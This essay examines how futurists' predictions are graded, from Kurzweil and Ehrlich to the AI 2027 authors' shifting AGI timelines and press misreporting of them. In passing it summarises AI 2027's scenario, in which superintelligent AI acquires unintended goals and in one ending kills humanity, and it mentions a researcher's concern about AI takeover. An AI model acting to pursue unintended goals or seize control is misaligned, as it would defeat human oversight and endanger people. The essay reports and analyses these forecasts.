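A forecaster can also get a high score by choosing easy claims. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made extreme predictions. This takes good judgment, but Luu points out that the method will never give early warning of a large change.

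### Authors who looked back

Forecasters can change the date of a failed prediction without learning from the failure. The biologist Paul Ehrlich did this while keeping his underlying theory. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, according to Luu, Ehrlich changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s", published an even more alarming book in 1990, and later denied ever having made predictions.

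Kurzweil has also moved his dates. In 2001 he expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 his date for this was 2029, so it had moved back about 18 years in 15 years. Moving a date back that fast isn't always a mistake. Luu's stronger objection is that Kurzweil kept extending exponential trends in the same way after most results had contradicted his predictions.

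Kurzweil admits to individual misses. When Fortune (2017) asked for one, he named his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009. In the same interview he repeated his claim of 86% accuracy, four years after Armstrong's volunteers had put his accuracy at less than half that. Admitting a miss does little good if forecasters don't also revise their estimate of their own accuracy.

Another difficulty is that authors who return to a vague prediction can decide what it meant. Around 1950 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was ready for whoever paid for it, and in 1965 he added that "now we are paying for it". He apparently counted government spaceflight as a success, but Arb's grader thought he had meant commercial travel and marked the prediction wrong.

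Yegge, by contrast, thought readers had been too generous and gave himself a lower score than Luu had. Luu believes that good predictors tend to be this hard on themselves, which fits Tetlock's finding that foxes learn more from failure than hedgehogs do. But Luu chose Yegge and the other accurate predictors from memory, knowing they had done well, and a handful of people chosen that way can't show that self-criticism made them accurate.

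On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, with dates running to 2050, and he planned from the start to review them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual public reviews. Because the review dates are fixed, he can't wait for a year that makes him look good, but he still grades himself.

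### Kurzweil's 2029

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. In June 2024 he told the AI critic Gary Marcus that he had neither revised nor redefined the forecast. Marcus (2024) reported that by AGI Kurzweil meant AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, however, Kurzweil described AGI as matching experts in every field at once, which is much harder. If he now means the harder target, he has become more optimistic without changing the year.

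Kurzweil has kept the same date for AGI for 25 years, which doesn't by itself show that he is anchored to it. He was extrapolating the growth of computing power, and on that view AGI was never due in 2010, so its absence then gave him no reason to change his date. If he had thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive in any year, each year without it should have pushed his date back.

But Kurzweil had a reason to become less confident. By 2020, most of the same book's predictions for 2019 had failed, and they came from the same way of thinking. This counts against his 2029 date for AGI, though perhaps not heavily. A commenter on Armstrong's grading noticed that Kurzweil's software predictions had done much better than his hardware and biology ones, and AGI is mostly a question of software.

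AI progress since then points strongly the other way. By mid-2026 the best models scored about 83% on a test of professional knowledge work, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Other forecasters have moved much closer to Kurzweil's forecast. According to TWiT, experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 expected AGI to take a hundred years. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Kurzweil told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2029 was starting to look conservative.

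Suppose a forecaster in 1999 gave AGI by 2029 a 30% chance. The failures of 2019 were, let's say, half as likely if that date was right as if it was wrong, and the progress of the following years was four times as likely. These ratios are invented, but they show what updating would look like:

| Point in time | Chance of AGI by 2029 |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 30% |
| After the failures of 2019 | 18% |
| After the progress of the 2020s | 46% |

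A good forecaster would therefore have lost some confidence in the 2029 date, then become more confident in it than at the start. Someone who ignored the evidence would have stayed at 30%. Both could have named the same year throughout. Recent progress makes Kurzweil's date look far better than most experts in 2000 would have believed, and it may turn out to be right. But he published a year without a history of probabilities, and the year alone doesn't show how he weighed the evidence.

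### Two texts about AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Thane (2025), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reread it and found it "surprisingly prescient". It had anticipated models that reason step by step, complicated systems built around them, heavy investment in apps that didn't quite work, and AI's continuing trouble acting independently.

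Thane listed matches but didn't count every claim or say how many failed, so the list doesn't show how accurate the predictions were overall. It's also hard to know how difficult they were. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the story about right when it came out. He thinks people make unusually good predictions by paying attention to the right things while few others do, and then extending the trends fairly simply.

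That may be a real skill, but it won't necessarily carry over to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo considers the later scenario more speculative because in it, after about two years of ordinary progress, AI begins to speed up its own development. A good record of forecasting ordinary progress is only weak evidence that he can forecast what comes after it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is an argument, not a story, but it does give dates, including a "strikingly plausible" arrival of AGI by 2027. One grader sorted eight of its main predictions two years later:

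| Verdict in mid-2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025/26; computing power and algorithms keep improving at the stated pace; investment rises toward a trillion dollars |
| Wrong | Openly available models fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead |
| Open | AGI by 2027; a US government AGI project by 2027/28 |
| Too early | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence and a decisive national advantage in the 2030s |

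The one "wrong" verdict, on Aschenbrenner's claim that open models would fade, depends on how the claim is read. Open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones, so they had not faded, but he was right if he meant only that the very best models would stay closed. The grader read the claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have, and said in advance what evidence would change each verdict. For instance, the verdict on this claim would return to "open" if the gap grew past about 18 months for two generations of models.

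"On track" is also a weaker result than it sounds, because someone who expected AGI in 2040 could have predicted the same rise in investment. The claims that distinguish Aschenbrenner's forecast from that person's are mostly still open or too early to grade. The grader also didn't examine whether Aschenbrenner had revised anything.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts without stories

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded forecasts that had no story attached. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All the forecasters were promised anonymity and answered at a rate of about one country a minute.

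The forecasters' Brier scores, doubled to match the 0-to-2 scale and averaged over all three horizons, were:

| Topic | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Changes to borders | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On both topics they beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and it fell faster for borders.

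These scores aren't comparable with Kahn and Wiener's much lower 45%, because most of the changes that Tetlock and colleagues asked about never happened. Even over 25 years, only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change, and forecasters got credit for every country they correctly expected to stay the same. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a chance, and they concede that the period was placid. Technology changes faster, and technology futurists rarely publish predictions about what will stay the same.

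The study avoids several problems with grading futurists. The researchers defined the events in advance, the forecasters gave probabilities, and nobody could quietly drop the failures. The study shows that some 25-year forecasts contain real information, but it can't show whether leaving out the story helped, because no group wrote one. The researchers also didn't ask the forecasters to revise their answers as the years passed, so the study can't show whether they would have updated well.

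### The futures nobody grades

Graders mostly study people they have heard of, which distorts the results through survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 people each publish five predictions, each with a 50% chance of coming true. About 31 people will get all five right by luck. If readers remember those 31 and forget the rest, the 31 will look like experts, but they will get only about half of their next five right.

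Selection affects individual predictions as well as people. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, and few readers will look up the other 480.

Karnofsky tried to avoid the problem by choosing writers famous for their fiction and grading only their non-fiction. This helps, but writers whose futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to become famous. The problem is clearer with *What 2026 Looks Like*. People went back to it in 2025 because its author had just published a much more famous scenario, and they might never have reread a similar story by someone since forgotten.

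The bias can also make futurists look worse than they are. Bold predictions attract attention and usually fail, so a list of famous futurists may include disproportionately many people who are often wrong. A cautious writer who correctly said in 1999 that most things would change slowly is unlikely to be on Wikipedia's list. It's therefore hard to say whether the published hit rates are too high or too low.

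Looking at many authors at once should reduce the distortion. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way. Specialists in a technology were no more accurate about it than other people, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Even this sample includes only predictions that somebody recorded and kept.

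Luu's simpler test for a single forecaster counts only the predictions that come due after the grader first noticed the forecaster. Luu says Yegge passed it. Anyone can apply the test to a scenario published today by saving the full text now and setting a date to grade all of it, whether or not the author is still famous by then.

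## What the authors of AI 2027 did with their forecasts after publication

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*, have published new forecasts every few months since the scenario came out in April 2025, usually with reasons. Their dates moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026. Few people who published a dated scenario have documented their changes of mind so fully. Kurzweil, by contrast, published one year for AGI and has kept it for a quarter of a century.

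### How the story got its dates

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By late 2025 OpenBrain has an AI that is good at coding and hacking, and by March 2027 it has superhuman AI coders. Superintelligence with goals nobody intended arrives by the end of that year. Appendices to the story give numerical forecasts. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave the particular goals the AIs develop perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

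The team began the first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By February 2025 his median was 2028, mainly because Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had convinced him that AI could do well on benchmarks (standard tests) long before it could do the real work. The team kept the story set in 2027, which he still considered the single most likely year.

The team has said that the modal year for most of its members was around 2027 or 2028. One reader, who had heard Kokotajlo describe the method as repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, objected that this makes a story run too fast. Suppose a story has six steps, and each will most likely take three months but takes five on average because some delays are long. A writer who picks the most likely duration every time finishes in 18 months, while the average total is 30. Even the most likely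 total is 28 months if the durations are independent and follow a gamma distribution, a common lopsided curve.

### The medians

Kokotajlo and Lifland have forecast dates for several milestones, so it matters which milestone a date refers to. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder is an earlier milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

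| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
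| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Likely during 2027 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed back his median forecast for AGI by about two and a half years, and Lifland pushed his back by about three and a half. A median forecast also moves later as time passes without the event, but those nine months would probably explain no more than a year or so of either shift.

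In the table, Kokotajlo's December 2030 date is for AGI and his mid-2028 date is for the Automated Coder, so the two-and-a-half-year gap between them makes the later change look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the April shift for AGI at about 1.5 years for both men.

In August the team also began forecasting what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. Until then, it hadn't settled whether it was allowing for governments slowing AI down. The change may be why some of the August dates are earlier.

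Lifland's forecast range is so wide that a shift of a year or two hardly changes it. In August he gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's equivalent range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030.

### Moving later in 2025

In 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, the appendix meant to justify the early arrival of superhuman coders. The model extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. One of titotal's main objections was to a version of that trend in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the last.

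If the length of tasks AI can do first doubles in 5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. AI would be able to do tasks of unlimited length in a little over four years, whether it starts with tasks of a minute or a day. The assumed shape of the curve largely determines the date, and a few years of data can't establish that shape. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* later accepted much of this. In it, Lifland and his co-authors listed disagreement over how far the trend bends upward among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task lengths, because it can lead to vastly different predictions.

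titotal also pointed out that the model gave dates years later than the story's. One of the scenario's authors replied that the corrected medians were 2029 and 2030, but that the models still gave superhuman coders a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. The same author apologised for having updated the forecast without announcing it.

In July Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections to the model and an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. He had already added more than a year to the original model's forecast of superhuman coders in December 2028, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify.

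The team then rebuilt the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version did. Much of the difference arose because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. That speedup drives the story through 2027, so within eight months of publishing AI 2027, the team had lowered its estimate of the scenario's most important quantity.

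### The story as a ruler

Kokotajlo and Lifland never rewrote the scenario to match their new medians. They use it as a ruler instead. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete path for the future.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the path or heading somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
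4. Make the forecast faster or slower to match.

In February 2026 the forecasters compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, a value OpenAI reached by October. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Overall, the forecasters estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

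Dividing the number of months between April 2025 and an event in the story by the pace converts that pace into dates. An event set at the start of January 2027 was 21 months away at publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and happen in December 2027. An event set in January 2028 was 33 months away, so it would take about 51 months and happen in June 2029. The story's rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027, would therefore run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

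The dates are sensitive to the estimate of the pace:

| Pace compared with the scenario | Events due in January 2027 | Events due in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The team adjusted the 65% result for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, which moved the window to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

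A single ratio doesn't show which parts of the scenario are late. One critic noted that, on the team's own figures, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had implied for that point, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The AI Futures Project said the shortfall arose mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. On either account, the research speedup that drives the scenario had barely begun, so it was hard to see how events could be two thirds of the way along the predicted path.

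The method also depends on the check in step 3, because a measure based on the story can only show how far events have moved along the story's path. The published steps don't include a threshold for deciding that events are heading somewhere else. By August the team had found some clear departures. In the story, China's government consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 and gives them large amounts of computing power, and the team thought it would have heard if that had happened. OpenBrain has also protected itself against organised cybercriminals by then, which the team did not think any leading company had done. These misses didn't lower the percentage, which covers only quantitative predictions.

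### The same predictions, graded at 58% and at 84%

The February grade depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. The team first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue and then across categories, which gave 58–66% depending on whether it used means or medians. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap comes mostly from computing power, which supplied 7 of the 15 predictions and had grown roughly on schedule. If those seven were at 100% of the predicted pace and the other eight, in four categories of two, were at 50%, the average over predictions would be (7 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ 15, or 73%. The average over the five categories would be (100% + 4 × 50%) ÷ 5, or 60%. The team reasonably preferred the category average, which gave it a lower grade, because it thinks the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes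 with a given amount of computing power.

Another difference came from a mistake in the team's published chart, which forecast the length of coding tasks that AI could complete but didn't match the team's model. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the chart, but at 104% of the pace on a typical path from the model that reached superhuman coders in March 2027. A critic holding the team to what it published would use the 66% figure.

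In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which was grading its own work, raised the grade from 65% to 70–90%. By then it had dropped some old predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, which had gone badly, and for computing power in late 2025, which had gone fairly well. Old predictions are less useful for measuring the current pace, but dropping them means that part of the increase may come from the change in method rather than a change in the pace itself.

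In August, Kokotajlo reasoned that progress at 75% of AI 2027's pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring it in early 2028. He said he accounted for this by moving his model's median one month earlier.

### Moving earlier in 2026

Most of the April revision came from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length kept growing quickly as new models came out. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also reached $2.5 billion in yearly revenue nine months after its release.

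Kokotajlo made another change based on judgment. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year after seeing how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time. By this simple arithmetic, roughly a third of the shift in his forecast came from lowering the requirement. He may well have been right to lower it, but an attachment to early dates could influence a choice like this without anyone noticing.

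By August the team preferred another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling their speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speedup. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would put it in November 2027.

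Forecasts based on task lengths, programmers' speed and company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before the team calculated the results. The team still conceded that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing the inputs, and that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version before choosing his. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the same people choose the inputs to all of them.

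### November's surprise

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic, based on eleven weeks of interviewing staff and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR also said it was confident that growth in computing power was not the cause.

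Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. (A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7.) That speedup came five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

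They used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
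| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November | Median of February 2027 |

All the team's forecasters concluded that this system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

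Whether this revision was too large depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Its estimate fell to 1.4 times the old rate when it included other developers' models, and its measure covers well-specified tasks, which may not be typical of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

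Keeping only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup treats that figure as close to certain, but Bayes' rule can give a much lower probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1.7-fold speedup a 4% chance, and a report like METR's is five times as likely if the speedup is real as if it isn't. The probability then rises to only 17%. If the report is twenty times as likely, it rises to 45%. Lifland and colleagues had reason to update more than in this example, because such a large surprise was also evidence that their model, and so the 4%, was wrong. But they said they had hurried to publish, and they reached no strong conclusion about where the model had failed.

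If METR is right, the team overcorrected in 2025. Its new model had pushed the dates back largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less than in the scenario, and by late 2026 the actual speedup was ahead of the scenario's. Someone who had kept the scenario's figure would have been closer to METR's estimate. But the evidence available in 2025 did point to a smaller speedup, so refusing to update would not have been a better policy.

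### Forecasters who wrote no scenario

If publishing the story distorted the authors' judgment, people who forecast the same things without writing a story should have revised differently.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is the closest comparison. In April 2025 its median for superhuman coders was 2032, later than Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how the scenario's authors drifted toward that date during 2025, then "snapped back" toward earlier dates by about 1.5 years in early 2026. FutureSearch made a roughly similar change at about the same time, moving its own date one year earlier, to 2031.

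But FutureSearch had helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, and the story influenced its revision. It cited resemblances between the story and real events, such as the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic and an AI that became a strong hacker as a by-product of learning to code. It admitted that it couldn't measure how many of the story's details had come true but still raised its probability for later parts of the story, so a scenario can apparently influence a reader as much as an author.

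The AI 2025 survey offers a larger comparison. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results together with the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
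| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

AI 2027 and the survey respondents both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, so writing a story probably didn't cause that error. AI 2027 did better on revenue. Its figure for the leading company was about 90% of OpenAI's actual revenue, while the survey's median was about 53% of the three companies' total. However, AI 2027 was published a few months after the survey, which had given its respondents an out-of-date starting figure.

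Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the sample wasn't neutral. They forecast about as well as the respondents who expected this later, which suggests that the events of one year are weak evidence about who is right on the longer-term question.

Other groups were further off, and they underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had expected the least progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for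 the largest company by then, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but bases this partly on the team's own grade of 70–90%.

Comparing revisions is more useful here than comparing accuracy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought the past year might bring very fast progress, but in August 2025 he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). Kokotajlo, who had discussed this with him, moved his own median to the end of 2029 that month. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was also too slow. He had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

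### Evidence, or the pull of 2027?

The authors' 2025 revisions are the best evidence that they could update freely. They had publicly attached their names to 2027, but when the news suggested a later date, they moved their forecasts back by years and announced the change. People bound by a public commitment should have found this hard. Kokotajlo was also used to making large changes. His median for AGI had moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, before he began writing the scenario.

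The authors could still have underreacted. The stock analysts whom Beshears and Milkman studied also revised in the right direction after a public miss, but by a third less than their colleagues. A critic would need to know how far Kokotajlo's forecasts should have moved to detect a similar shortfall in them.

The team's return to 2027 looks more suspicious. They wrote the November post within days, and its title places the intelligence explosion "in 2027 After All". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who also takes short timelines seriously, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). People who spent a year on a story in which this happens in 2027 may find the evidence for it more convincing than others do.

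However, Kokotajlo is the only forecaster on the team known to have had 2027 as a personal median. Lifland's median for AGI had never been earlier than 2031, so he wasn't returning to an old forecast of his own. Brendan Halstead, who wasn't one of the scenario's five authors, published his first forecast in August, with a median of January 2029 for the Automated Coder, and he also came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. All three work with the scenario every day, so it may still have influenced them all, but that shared influence can't simply be forecasters anchoring on their own published dates.

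Many people who had not published a scenario also revised their forecasts in the same two weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz thought many of these updates were months overdue. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. On Mowshowitz's view, the *AI 2027* team was also slow to return to its own scenario, whereas a commitment to 2027 would have made it return sooner.

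These facts suggest that the forecasters were responding to evidence rather than showing a strong commitment effect, but they don't rule out a moderate one. In 2026 the evidence and the story pointed to the same year, so biased and unbiased forecasters would both have moved their forecasts there. The comparison forecasters don't provide a control. FutureSearch worked on the scenario's appendix, the survey's respondents came largely from the same community, and Kokotajlo has said that he partly defers to Greenblatt and Lifland. If they all read the same story and the same METR charts, their agreement could reflect a shared bias.

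To measure how the scenario affected Kokotajlo's later forecasts, we would need to know what he would have predicted if he had written it but not published it, and if he had never written one. Randomly assigning a large group of forecasters to publish scenarios or not could provide a substitute for this comparison, but nobody has run that experiment on AI timelines.

The end of 2027 will provide a partial test, because the team has now given probabilities for that deadline. The result may still be unclear, because the forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. If companies do so and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the team can fairly say that its condition wasn't met. Critics would do better to agree with the team before the deadline on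 how much slowing counts as substantial.

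## How readers and the press used the 2027 date

Kokotajlo and Lifland could revise their forecasts in a blog post, but they had much less control over what readers remembered. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Many others learned of it only through news reports, which often presented the year the authors considered most likely as the year they expected.

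### From a likely year to a prediction

The scenario's title gave only one year, but the authors hedged at the launch. Astral Codex Ten's post announcing the scenario had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The first footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted in *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, explained that the story showed something like the authors' mode and that their median date for AGI was "somewhat longer".

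Some outlets kept part of the uncertainty. In May 2025 the New York Times podcast Interesting Times introduced Kokotajlo's forecast as suggesting that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. Two months later Cityview (2025), a local paper in Iowa, told readers that by 2027 "AI assistants will be thinking and acting at 100 times human speed". It also presented as the forecast a passage from one of the scenario's two endings, in which people realise they are obsolete. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* attached the year to the wrong event, since AI kills everyone in mid-2030 in the darker ending, and the other ending is more hopeful.

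The AI 2027 team had picked the title after a survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", a sequel to his 2021 story, and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He later said that only the third of his choices would have been better than the title they used. A reader urged the team to rename the scenario because many people remember only the title. Kokotajlo replied that this seemed like a lot of effort to repeat what they had been saying from the beginning, but conceded that they might have to do it.

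### Checking the January 2026 coverage

At the end of December 2025 the team released its new model, which gave later dates. Several outlets reported this in January, and AI Futures Project responded with a list of their errors. It accused them of three things:

- implying that the authors had been confident about 2027
- comparing the old most likely year with what the new model produced when every input was set to its median
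- treating the default forecast on the model's website, which used Lifland's inputs, as Kokotajlo's view

The group faulted the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror, though not all for the same errors. Its complaints about the first three are mostly correct. The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's text, under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's article was *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and Inc's was *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (Sheridan, 2026).

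| Alleged error | Guardian text | Independent | Inc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied confidence in 2027 | Only partly | Not accused, and didn't | Yes |
| Compared the old mode with the new model's output | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not accused |
| Gave Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, though not accused |

The Guardian's article opened with an expert who had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", but later explained that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The authors' complaint about implied confidence is therefore fair to the opening but not to the article as a whole. Their other complaints are stronger. The article compared 2027 with "the early 2030s" for autonomous coding and presented this as a revision by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, but Kokotajlo's own median for that milestone was late 2029.

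The Independent correctly called 2027 the most likely year. It attributed 2034, the new date for superintelligence, to the group's model and quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030" separately. But it also described "about a three-year delay", which readers could not have reconciled with the seven years between 2027 and 2034.

Inc's article was the least accurate. Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story, that happens three years later, and only in one ending. The article then gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's new forecast for superintelligence, but that date was apparently the website's default. The authors were too lenient in accusing Inc only of implying confidence.

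These mistakes made the revision look much bigger than it was. A change from 2027 to 2034 would be seven years, but neither Kokotajlo's nor Lifland's median for AGI had moved by more than about three and a half.

### What the authors hadn't shown

AI Futures Project was partly to blame for this. It admitted that it hadn't reported the new mode or the old medians very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare mode with mode or median with median had to search for the numbers. It also said that other readers had struggled to follow how its views had changed.

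The front-page footnote apparently didn't give Kokotajlo's median of 2028. The timelines appendix gave the medians of Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, because they had written it. So the obvious places to look didn't include a median for Kokotajlo, whose change of mind the January articles reported, although he did mention his longer timeline in interviews.

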